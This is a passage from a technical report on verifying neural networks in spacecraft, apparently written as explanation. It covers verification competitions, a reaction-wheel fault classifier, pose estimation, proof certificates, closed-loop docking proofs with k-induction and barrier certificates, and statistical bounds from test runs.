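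Interval arithmetic also succeeds if the pieces are small enough. For a piece of width w above x = 1, it gives an upper limit of 1 + w, so splitting the range into 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 completes the proof. Splitting works well with one or five inputs. But halving the range of each of InnoCube's 39 inputs once would produce about 550 billion boxes, so for networks with that many inputs, tools often split on the sign of a neuron's input instead.

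A split on a neuron has a drawback that the example also shows. Suppose the tool fixes relu(x − 1) at 0, which is correct only where x − 1 is at most 0. If it then calculates the limit of f(x) = x over the original range, it gets 2 again, because it has not used the fact that x is now at most 1. β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the limit with a multiplier β, which must not be negative:

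f(x) ≤ x − β(x − 1).

This is valid because x − 1 is not positive in this case. With β = 1, the limit becomes 1. The tool tunes the β values together with the slopes and handles many parts of the problem at once on a graphics processor.

### Worst cases and actual run times

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running it through the network, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three terms each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one inner layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly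 when the formula has a solution.

No one knows whether any method can solve all such problems quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Computer scientists used to base stronger claims on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic (2026) published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that verifying a network must take exponential time. The refutation does not by itself speed up today's tools, since translating a network into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger.

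The worst case is a poor guide to a particular network. VNN-COMP has tested verification tools on a fixed set of problems every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which tries an ordinary search for counterexamples and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 46%.

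For a small satellite controller, the most relevant benchmark is probably ACAS Xu. Each of its networks has about 13,000 weights, close to InnoCube's 11,000. When researchers introduced the benchmark, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds. This is encouraging, although InnoCube's network has 39 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

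The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights and classified photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within a total time limit of six hours, using one cloud computer with a single graphics card, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The size of X and the structure of the network can matter more than the number of weights. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of the problems in a benchmark of much smaller image networks, which the organisers had chosen partly because the same tool had previously failed on them. On traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

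A vendor can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification, though this makes the network less accurate. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the tools could prove that it stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 0.8% of full brightness. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 3%, classified 57% correctly, and the tools could prove that it stayed correct under those changes for only 35%. Changes in lighting in orbit can alter an image's brightness by far more than 3%.

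### A fault detector for reaction wheels

The published case closest to a satellite's own hardware is *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used Marabou on a program meant to run on a satellite and warn the ground before a reaction wheel fails. The program reads a series of spin rates and friction torques and classifies the wheel as normal or as having one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

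Most of the program is conventional. It fits a simple model of friction to the measurements and compares average friction with fixed thresholds to recognise anomalies A and B. Anomalies C and D show up as characteristic jumps in friction. The program sorts these jumps by size into two histograms and gives each histogram to a small network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons. In validation tests, the whole program recognised at least 98% of cases of each anomaly.

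The team wanted to know how much noise the measurements could contain before the answer changed. It could not include the conventional part in a proof, since that part was written in Python and involved calculations that no available tool could handle. Instead, it took a measured series, disturbed it ten times, and calculated a histogram each time. The lowest and highest values of each bar defined the box X, and Marabou searched this box for a histogram that the network would put in a different class. Each query had 13 constraints and 60 variables, small enough for Marabou to give a definite answer every time.

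The tests covered six disturbances, starting at a strength of 0.1%:

| Disturbance | Effect on the two networks |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The least harmful of the three kinds of random noise |
| Gaussian noise | More harmful; at high strength it can hide an anomaly |
| Poisson noise | The most harmful; at high strength the rate of possible missed anomalies reached 100% |
| Slow drift of a sensor | Little change |
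| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% of measurements | Little change for most classes |
| Rescaling of the whole signal | Above 2%, often a different urgency level, but detection of the anomaly held up fairly well |

In one example, Gaussian noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude produced a box in which Marabou found a counterexample. The original wheel had anomaly C at the lowest urgency, but the network assigned the counterexample's histogram the middle urgency. An operator would probably mind this error much less than a missed anomaly, so the team also counted the two kinds of error separately.

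These results are exact for the boxes, but the boxes only approximate the histograms the real wheel would produce. Ten disturbed series cannot cover every possible effect of noise, so a real histogram may fall outside the box. Using 100 series made the box about 2% wider and took roughly nine times as much computation. The box also contains combinations of bars that no real series would produce, so some counterexamples may be impossible in flight. The proofs cover only the two small networks, not the conventional code that runs before them.

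Longuet and colleagues also proved broader statements that do not depend on a chosen series. For example, the network always reports the highest urgency of anomaly C if no bar exceeds the maximum seen for that class and a weighted sum of the bars lies between 2.56 and 4.29. Every correctly classified example of that class met these conditions. For the lowest urgency, similar conditions left out 11% of the examples. The team found none that worked for the middle urgency or for any level of anomaly D. Such conditions are useful because a simple onboard program could check whether each new histogram meets them.

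The study is less helpful as an example of independent verification. Two of its four authors had also designed the classifier, and nobody else can repeat the proofs because the data and the algorithm are confidential.

### Position and orientation from images

A docking spacecraft may use a neural network to estimate its target's position from camera images. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof method for a similar task, estimating the position and orientation of a parked aircraft from an image. A network finds 23 keypoints on the aircraft, such as points on its wings and fuselage, and a conventional algorithm then calculates the position and orientation that best fit those points.

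The requirement applies to the final estimate, but verification tools work on the network. Luo's team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, therefore calculated how far each keypoint could move before the estimate exceeded its permitted error. The team then treated every pixel as a class, which turned "the keypoint stays within this area" into a classification property that existing tools could handle. It also replaced the network's softmax operation with a simpler one and analysed which properties carried over.

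This choice of X also suits cameras better than letting each pixel change independently. The user supplies an original image and several altered versions, such as brighter or blurred ones, and X contains every weighted average of them. These averages represent changes in brightness and contrast exactly, but not changes in viewpoint, because averaging two pictures taken from different angles produces a double exposure rather than the view from halfway between. A proof for one view of a satellite would therefore have to be repeated for many others.

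*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) avoids the dependence on chosen images by limiting the target to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign. Geometry then determines which pixels the object fills from any camera position. The researchers expressed this calculation in a form that resembles a network and used it to train an estimator with a guaranteed maximum error over a whole range of positions. In tests with a real event-based camera, which records changes in brightness, estimates for a traffic sign agreed with the guarantee.

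The guarantee holds only if the whole target is visible, views from clearly different positions look different, and the black-and-white image differs from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. A flat marker next to a docking port could meet these conditions if glare and shadow altered few enough pixels. The method would not help with a damaged satellite of unknown shape, which is where a learned component is most attractive.

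### The specification problem

The approach works for the flat marker because its image can be written as a formula, which is not possible for "a correct image of a satellite." Cordeiro and colleagues consider this a basic obstacle, since the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise definition. The common substitute is a set of small regions around known examples. For the Moon tracker, even perfect proofs of local robustness would cover only the regions around 40 images, and an image of the Moon in a different phase could lie outside all of them.

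A controller is easier to specify because its inputs are physical quantities, but a simple box of input ranges can still include physically impossible cases. InnoCube's network receives current and previous rotation rates. A box that lets these vary independently includes a jump from rest to a fast spin in one second, which the satellite's wheels could never cause. The network may well fail there, giving the checker a counterexample of no practical importance. To exclude it, the checker has to limit how much the rates can change and justify those limits from the satellite's mass and wheel torque.

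Engineers also have to translate requirements into the numbers that the network receives. An engineer may write a limit in degrees per second while the network expects a rate scaled to lie between −1 and 1. An error in the conversion produces a valid proof of the wrong statement. In VNN-LIB, the usual file format, even a one-line robustness property for an image can take a couple of thousand lines, and the author must describe what would violate the requirement instead of the requirement itself. Until 2026 the format had no formal definition, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. Version 2.0 has a precise grammar and type checking.

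Some mistakes produce the same result as a successful proof. If a typing error puts an input's lower limit above its upper limit, X is empty and the tool correctly reports that it contains no counterexample. An outside checker can guard against this by confirming that X contains a few known observations and by submitting a requirement that should fail. In the two-neuron example, a limit of 0.9 should produce a counterexample such as x = 1.

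Even a sensible property of a single command is of limited use in verifying a controller. A torque that opposes a satellite's turn can still be so strong that it sets the satellite swinging, and only an analysis over time would reveal this.

### Solver bugs and proof checkers

A verification tool is a complicated program and can contain errors. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. Most of these failures came from one unfinished entrant with a late programming error. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The tool's own developers had proposed that benchmark to expose such errors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it mainly by instructing an AI coding assistant over two months.

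These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the organisers normally discover one only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT had also made ten errors elsewhere, so its higher score could reflect either better performance or false proofs.

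Using general software verification tools on the network's code is currently no safer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven of them on 912 problems, with 15 minutes for each. Most attempts were inconclusive, and 3% of the answers were wrong. One tool declared ten unsafe programs safe.

A counterexample is easy to confirm, since anyone can run it through the network. For a proof, the solution is to make the solver write down its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. The two-neuron example shows how little the small program has to do. In the case where z is at least 0, the equations are

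y − a + b = 0, a − x = 0, b − z = 0, z − x + 1 = 0.

The solver supplies the multipliers 1, 1, −1 and −1. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and gets y − 1 = 0, which contradicts y > 1.5. In the other case, the third equation is b = 0, and the same multipliers give y = z + 1, which is at most 1 because z is not positive. The checker also confirms that the two cases cover every possibility. It doesn't need a simplex algorithm or a strategy for choosing splits. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

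*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended the solver Marabou to produce proof certificates. Some certificates were wrong even though the solver's conclusions were right, probably because of rounding, and they did not cover the simplifications Marabou makes before it starts solving. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove their programs correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly than the earlier one. The team has proved the new checker's core correct, but not yet the whole program.

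Certificates can also become very large. The time to check one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to its size, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), but a difficult proof may contain a great many cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps. The best reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. No such method can make every proof short unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

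Similar work has begun for bound propagation. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to recalculate the bounds that an outside solver reports and accept them only if they are justified. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proofs, though its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. The competition's results for very large networks therefore still depend on trust in the solvers.

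For a small controller, the vendor can run any solver for as long as it likes, then hand over the weights and a certificate. The outsider checks the certificate with a separate program and does not have to trust the vendor's solver or computers. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a flight processor rounds, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that even the order of additions can change the result. The outsider should also write the property to be proved, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a trivial requirement.

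## Proving properties of a network that steers a spacecraft

A proof about one command does not cover a whole manoeuvre, because each command changes the state in which the network chooses the next one. Suppose a spacecraft drifts towards another at 0.4 m/s, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.083 m/s each second. It needs almost a metre to stop. If it is still drifting at that speed half a metre away, full braking is the right command, but the two will still collide. A solver that checked only whether the network brakes at close range would report that the property holds, even though the network had already caused the collision by coasting for too long.

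A verifier therefore has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network and the spacecraft act on each other over time. If f is the network and g is the spacecraft's motion during one time step, the state x develops as

x(t+1) = g(x(t), f(x(t))).

An avoid property means that no starting state in a set I ever leads to an unsafe state in a set A:

for every x(0) in I and every t, x(t) is not in A.

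A reach property means that every starting state eventually leads to a set of goal states G:

for every x(0) in I, there is a t such that x(t) is in G.

A docking controller needs both a safety property, that it never causes a collision, and a reach property, that it eventually docks. A controller that kept its distance would satisfy the first but not the second. Without a deadline, no test can refute the reach property, because a spacecraft that has not docked yet might still do so.

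### A docking problem with four states

Several research groups have tried their methods on the same docking task, which Ravaioli and colleagues published as a benchmark in 2022. A 12 kg spacecraft, the deputy, approaches another, the chief. Both move in one plane, and the chief is always at the origin. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) and its velocity (vx, vy), which change as follows:

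rate of change of vx = 2n·vy + 3n²·x + Fx/12
rate of change of vy = −2n·vx + Fy/12

Fx and Fy are the thrusts that the network commands, each between −1 and 1 newton. The terms with n come from the chief's orbital motion, where n is its orbital rate of 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. These equations are linear, so the state after a fixed time step is a weighted sum of the old state and the thrust, and nearly all the difficulty of a proof comes from the network.

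The deputy must also obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance,

in metres and seconds. This allows about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and 0.2 m/s at contact. The deputy has docked when it comes within half a metre of the chief. The task leaves out rotation and the third dimension, so it is much simpler than a real docking.

The benchmark's original network has two inner layers of 256 neurons. Fully connected layers of that shape have about 68,000 weights and biases, six times as many as InnoCube's network.

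### Reachable sets

The reachable set is the set of all states the system can reach from the starting states. Tools usually cannot calculate it exactly, so they calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set never overlaps A, the avoid property holds. If it does overlap A, the result is inconclusive, because the spacecraft may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap. If the larger set lies entirely inside G at some step, the reach property holds.

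The excess tends to grow, because each step begins with the enlarged set from the step before. For example, if a position error e starts between −1 and 1, and the controller commands a correction of −e/2 at each step, the error halves each time. But a tool that tracks only the ranges of the error and the correction, but not how the correction depends on the error, adds a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of −1 to 1 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about ±58, while the real error is within ±0.001.

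The shape of the sets adds another error. Many tools store each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When the motion turns the set, the tool must draw a larger box around it, and engineers call the extra space wrapping error. If a square set turns by 10° at each step, its box is about 200 times as wide after one full turn, although the real set is back where it started.

Tools limit both errors by keeping formulas instead of ranges, by using shapes with slanted sides, or by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) combines formulas with splitting. It expresses the spacecraft's later state as a polynomial in its starting state, and divides the starting set wherever one polynomial is not accurate enough. Interval arithmetic and an upper estimate of the remaining error then turn the polynomials into guaranteed limits.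 The method can also give limits for an event, such as the closest approach to another object, even though different starting states reach the event at different times.

ESA's team applied this to a neural controller for relative motion and produced a map of patches within which every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances. An operator could use such a map by starting the manoeuvre only from a proven patch. The project description gives no computing times, so it is hard to judge how large a network the method can handle.

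Reachable sets have been disappointing on the docking task. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues from Stanford University and its partners tried three versions, and none gave a guarantee. They could not find a chain of sets that led forwards into the goal or, working backwards from the goal, large enough sets of states that were certain to reach it.

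The third version divided the states into cells and linked one cell to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. If no links had formed a loop or left the grid, every path would have ended at the goal. But a path through the cells can combine movements from different states, so it may describe a route that no spacecraft could follow. The team kept finding loops even after dividing the cells further, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

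Reachability tools have improved since then. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward analysis, so that neither has to cover the whole manoeuvre. They say the most precise methods still scale worst to large problems.

### k-induction

Ordinary induction proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Many true properties fail this test because a single step can make things worse for a while. With k-induction, the verifier considers k steps at a time, starting from any state in a region.

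When docking, the deputy sometimes has to move away first, for instance because it is already drifting outwards, so it is not always possible to prove that the distance keeps shrinking. Mandal and colleagues tried to prove a weaker property, that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a small fixed amount. They measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed in the same way, because solvers such as Marabou can handle absolute values but not square roots. Marabou then had to analyse k copies of the network in a row, linked by the equations of motion.

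Proof attempts on the original network took a long time, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k that the team tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 m from the chief and moved steadily away for many steps before turning around.

The team then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut each layer from 256 neurons to 20, leaving about 560 weights and biases. They also replaced the smooth activation function in each neuron with ReLU. The new reward measured distance as |x| + |y|, to match the property, and the network no longer received the spacecraft's speed and the speed limit as separate inputs. Training runs started within 5 m of the chief instead of 150 m. The resulting network flew almost straight to the goal.

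Marabou proved the property for this network at all positions up to 25 m from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s in each direction. The team had to split this space into 71 regions. The necessary k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and regions near the chief were the hardest. Even for a tiny controller, copying the network quickly enlarges the solver's problem. At k = 12, the copies alone contain 480 relus.

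The proof does not show that the deputy docks. Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the deputy must eventually start moving closer, but the property does not prevent it from drifting away again. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the missing property to future work. The argument also assumes that the deputy stays among the states that Marabou checked, and it does not cover the speed limit.

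### Lyapunov barrier certificates

A Lyapunov barrier certificate avoids long chains of steps altogether. It is a function V that gives every state a number, rather like a height on a map, and the controller always has to move downhill. The certificate needs three constants, α, β and ε, with α greater than β and ε greater than 0, and must meet these conditions:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
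- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If V starts at or below β, it can then only decrease, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. If V also has a minimum, it cannot decrease forever, so the spacecraft must enter the goal.

The earlier example of an error that halves at each step is a simple case. Suppose the starting errors are at most 1, the goal is an error below 0.1, and errors of 2 or more are unsafe. Then V = |e| is a certificate with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.05, because each step outside the goal reduces the error by at least 0.05. This certificate proves that the error reaches the goal within 20 steps. The bound is loose, since the error actually takes at most four steps, but the proof does not require sets that grow over time.

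For docking, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a second neural network for V. That network had two layers of 30 neurons, and the controller had two layers of 20. They first trained the controller by reinforcement learning, then trained both networks together until the conditions held at all the sampled states. Next, they used Marabou to search for a state that violated one of the conditions. If it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained both networks again. They repeated this until Marabou proved that no such state existed, or until 12 hours had passed.

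Earlier simulations had shown why the loop was worth the effort. Controllers learned to dock easily, but their safety varied unpredictably with the size of the network. A controller with 16 neurons per layer docked in all 4,000 trials but obeyed the speed limit in only 30% of them. One with 32 neurons per layer obeyed it in 5%, and one with 64 obeyed it in 100%.

The simplest version of the loop rarely succeeded, so the team made two changes. It fixed the value of V by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, which left the network less to learn. It also joined several certificates. An inner controller and certificate cover a small square around the chief, and each further pair only has to bring the deputy into the region that the previous certificate covers. The table shows the number of successful trials out of five for the last certificate in each case.

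| Starting positions, in each direction | Simplest version | V fixed in goal and unsafe region | Joined certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m | 1 | 5 | not needed |
| up to 2 m | 0 | 5 | not needed |
| up to 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| up to 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up to 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up to 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 |

Joining certificates therefore extended the proof from a square 6 m wide to one 22 m wide, about 13 times the area. The largest case used five pairs of networks and took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest trial at each stage. The spacecraft would have to carry all five controllers and a program to switch between them. Because the switch depends on the values of V, the spacecraft would also need most of the certificates on board.

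This result is much stronger than the k-induction proof because it covers both docking and the speed limit, but it has two practical limitations. The deputy must start at rest, so the proof may not apply if it arrives with some speed from an earlier phase of the approach. The proof also gives no useful limit on how long docking takes. With the team's ε of 10⁻⁷, the deputy could take up to ten million steps for every unit by which V falls. In simulation, the controllers typically docked in 50 to 60 steps, but a mission with limited fuel would need proof of a similar limit.

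### Twelve benchmarks and an unsolved docking problem

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification tools, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on the twelve problems from its 2025 edition. Their own tool, CLIPPER, extends branch and bound from the network to the whole closed loop. It can split a neuron's input or the state at any time step, and can keep formulas that link each state to earlier ones.

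In four of the twelve problems, simulations indicated that the required property was false. These are the results for the other eight:

| Problem | States | Inner layers | Time covered | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
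| Simple car model | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 79 s | 13 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 865 s | 265 s |
| Robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, more than any other tool. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, was faster on the simple car and both robots. This is probably because those systems turn, and CORA uses shapes with slanted sides while CLIPPER uses boxes.

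The attitude control result is the most encouraging for a satellite like InnoCube, whose network also has three layers of 64 neurons. But the benchmark network takes only six inputs, compared with InnoCube's 39, and the proof covers 30 steps of a tenth of a second, which is enough time for only three of InnoCube's commands. The property is also modest, since the satellite only has to avoid one box of unsafe states.

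In the docking problem, none of the six tools could prove that the deputy spacecraft obeys the speed limit for 40 one-second steps. They did not have to prove that it docks. Four tools gave inconclusive results, and two could not handle the network's smooth activation function. Along each axis, the deputy starts 70 to 106 m from the chief with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s. Random simulations found no violation, so the network may well be safe.

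The network's size is an obvious reason for the failure, but the starting set also makes the problem hard. At the corner of the set where the deputy is nearest and fastest, it moves at 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. One second of thrust at 0.1 newton in each direction would break the limit. A tool whose estimate of the thrust is even slightly too loose therefore gets an inconclusive result in the first few steps.

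The Stanford team's certificates do not contradict this result, because they apply to much smaller networks that the team trained for the purpose, and to starts at rest within 11 m.

All six tools also worked on a simplified version of the physics, which moves the deputy in one-second jumps using its velocity at the start of each second. At full thrust, this misplaces the deputy by about 4 cm per step in each direction, and it leaves out everything that happens between steps. Tools in the competition normally analyse continuous motion, so they might have done better. However, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in 2025 proved the property for the full starting set. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the competition.

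Researchers have also analysed smaller parts of the problem. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) calculated limits for the 256-neuron network from four starting sets. *POLAR-Express* (2023) used a starting square only 2 m wide, with one fixed velocity, and followed it for 120 steps. Covering the competition's starting positions would take 324 such squares, and the analysis of each would have to be repeated for many different velocities.

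### What the proofs assume

A closed-loop proof applies to a set of equations, and the spacecraft may not follow them. The docking benchmark includes no disturbances, keeps the deputy's mass at 12 kg although it burns fuel, and assumes that its thrusters deliver exactly what the network commands. A proof that assumed perfect wheels would have missed the delays in InnoCube's wheels, as the simulator did. An outside checker who took the equations from the vendor would have missed them too.

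A checker can allow for some error by adding a range of disturbances to each step, although this makes the reachable sets grow faster. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach. It adds an unknown component to the loop, which can stand for delays, thruster limits or missing physics, and assumes only general bounds on that component's behaviour. The resulting certificates show that any two trajectories converge, and they bound the effect of a disturbance on the result. The paper applies the method to a docking controller in which a network adds corrections to a conventional linear controller. Such a certificate shows that the motion settles down, but not that the deputy keeps to a speed limit on the way.

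The docking proofs above also assume that the network receives the exact position and velocity. In flight, sensors estimate these values. The camera-based method from Stanford described earlier would typically be about 22 cm off at a distance of 10 m, which is large compared with a docking region half a metre in radius.

Including the camera is harder still, because the checker needs equations for the image the camera would produce from every position. Akinwande and colleagues tried this for a car that brakes in front of an obstacle. A second neural network generated the camera image from the car's distance, so the tool could analyse the image, the controller and the car together. The system has only two state variables, distance and speed. Even so, an earlier study divided their range into 10,000 cells and could not show whether 3,868 of them were safe or unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues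 worked on those cells, and their experiments with images took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Any resulting proof applies to generated images, and real ones may contain glare, dirt or shadows that the generator never learned to produce.

The number of state variables is another obstacle. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) write that docking in three dimensions with rotation requires 13, while traditional methods that calculate reachable sets on a grid can handle five or six. They trained a neural network to approximate the set of states from which docking is possible, and used it to steer. In random simulations, this worked better than the alternatives they tried, but these results are not a proof.

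### Designing controllers for proof

One reply to these difficulties is that most of the networks were never meant to be verified, and that developers could choose networks designed for verification. The evidence for this is fairly good. The two robot controllers in the ARCH-COMP problems have the same size and task, but one was also trained to resist disturbed inputs. CORA verified that one in 7.4 seconds and the other in 265 seconds. The Stanford team made no progress with the original docking network, but succeeded after shrinking it and changing the reward used to train it.

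Kresse and colleagues go further by using a different type of controller, which learns in the same way as a neural network but ends up as a circuit of small lookup tables. It divides the possible states into cells and gives the same command everywhere within a cell. A reachability tool can therefore read the exact command from the table, whereas it would have to estimate a range for an ordinary network. If the analysis finds that a set of states could become unsafe, a program searches for other commands that would keep it safe. If it is too late for any command to help, the program goes back one step and tries again. It changes only the affected cells, so the controller behaves as before everywhere else.

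On the docking task, this method produced controllers that passed verification over 850 steps, from a larger starting region than the competition's. The analysis also covers the motion between steps. These results suggest that all six tools failed on the benchmark more because of the network than because of the docking task.

Smaller or simpler controllers may perform worse, however, and the ones that researchers have verified so far do jobs that hardly need a network. An engineer could probably write a conventional controller for a planar docking with linear equations and known positions. There is more reason to use a network when the controller has to work from images or handle complicated dynamics, but the proofs are weakest in those cases. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the US programme that worked with Stanford on the docking proofs, describes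 them as state of the art but limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics. The programme also relied on run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism corrects unsafe commands during flight.

Designing for proof also affects who can verify the controller. The training loop for certificates changes the controller, so running it on a vendor's finished network would produce a different network. The customer therefore has to ask for a verifiable design before training begins. If the vendor delivers a certificate with the controller, an outsider has much less to do, because each condition concerns at most one step. The outsider can check the conditions with another solver and, more importantly, with equations of motion based on separate measurements of the spacecraft. If the certificate holds for a mass of 12 kg but fails for 11.5 kg, the customer learns that the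 guarantee may stop holding as the spacecraft uses propellant.

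## Statistical testing with data the vendor has not seen

Proofs work best for small controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. For a network that reads camera images, a checker usually has to run it on examples and count the mistakes. This requires less from the vendor, because a checker who can run the network does not need its weights. But the result only estimates how often the network fails, and only for inputs like those in the test.

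### Why the checker needs a separate test set

Developers normally hold back some of their data during training and test the finished network on it. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain that this test estimates the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and its performance in use. Nobody can measure performance in use before launch, so the held-out data stand in for it. If a network finds a satellite in 99% of its training images but only 80% of the held-out ones, it has probably memorised details of the training images.

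Held-out data lose their value once somebody uses them to choose between networks. Suppose a vendor trains 20 networks, each of which fails on one image in ten, and tests them all on the same 25 images. Each network has a 7% chance of passing all 25. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 77% chance that at least one network passes, and the vendor can truthfully report a network with no failures in 25 tests. A checker avoids this by building a test set, keeping it secret and using it only on the delivered network. If that network fails and the vendor repairs it, the checker needs new examples.

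A vendor's held-out data tend to share any flaws in its training data, such as shadows that a rendering program draws incorrectly, so the checker's data should come from a different source.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose that a network fails each test with probability p and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

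(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A network whose failure probability p is above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If the network passes them all, the checker can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is no higher than the limit. This confidence level describes how reliably the method rejects networks worse than the limit. It does not mean that this network has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

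The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

Hobbs and colleagues ran eight tests with their satellite's attitude control electronics. Eight tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in three. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the checker would need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to show a rate of at most 0.1%. The checker also has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will accept too many bad networks.

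Tests are often less independent than they look. For example, 3,000 test images might come from only 30 simulated approaches to a satellite. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, and bad lighting may affect every image in an approach. The checker then has closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

### Very high reliability

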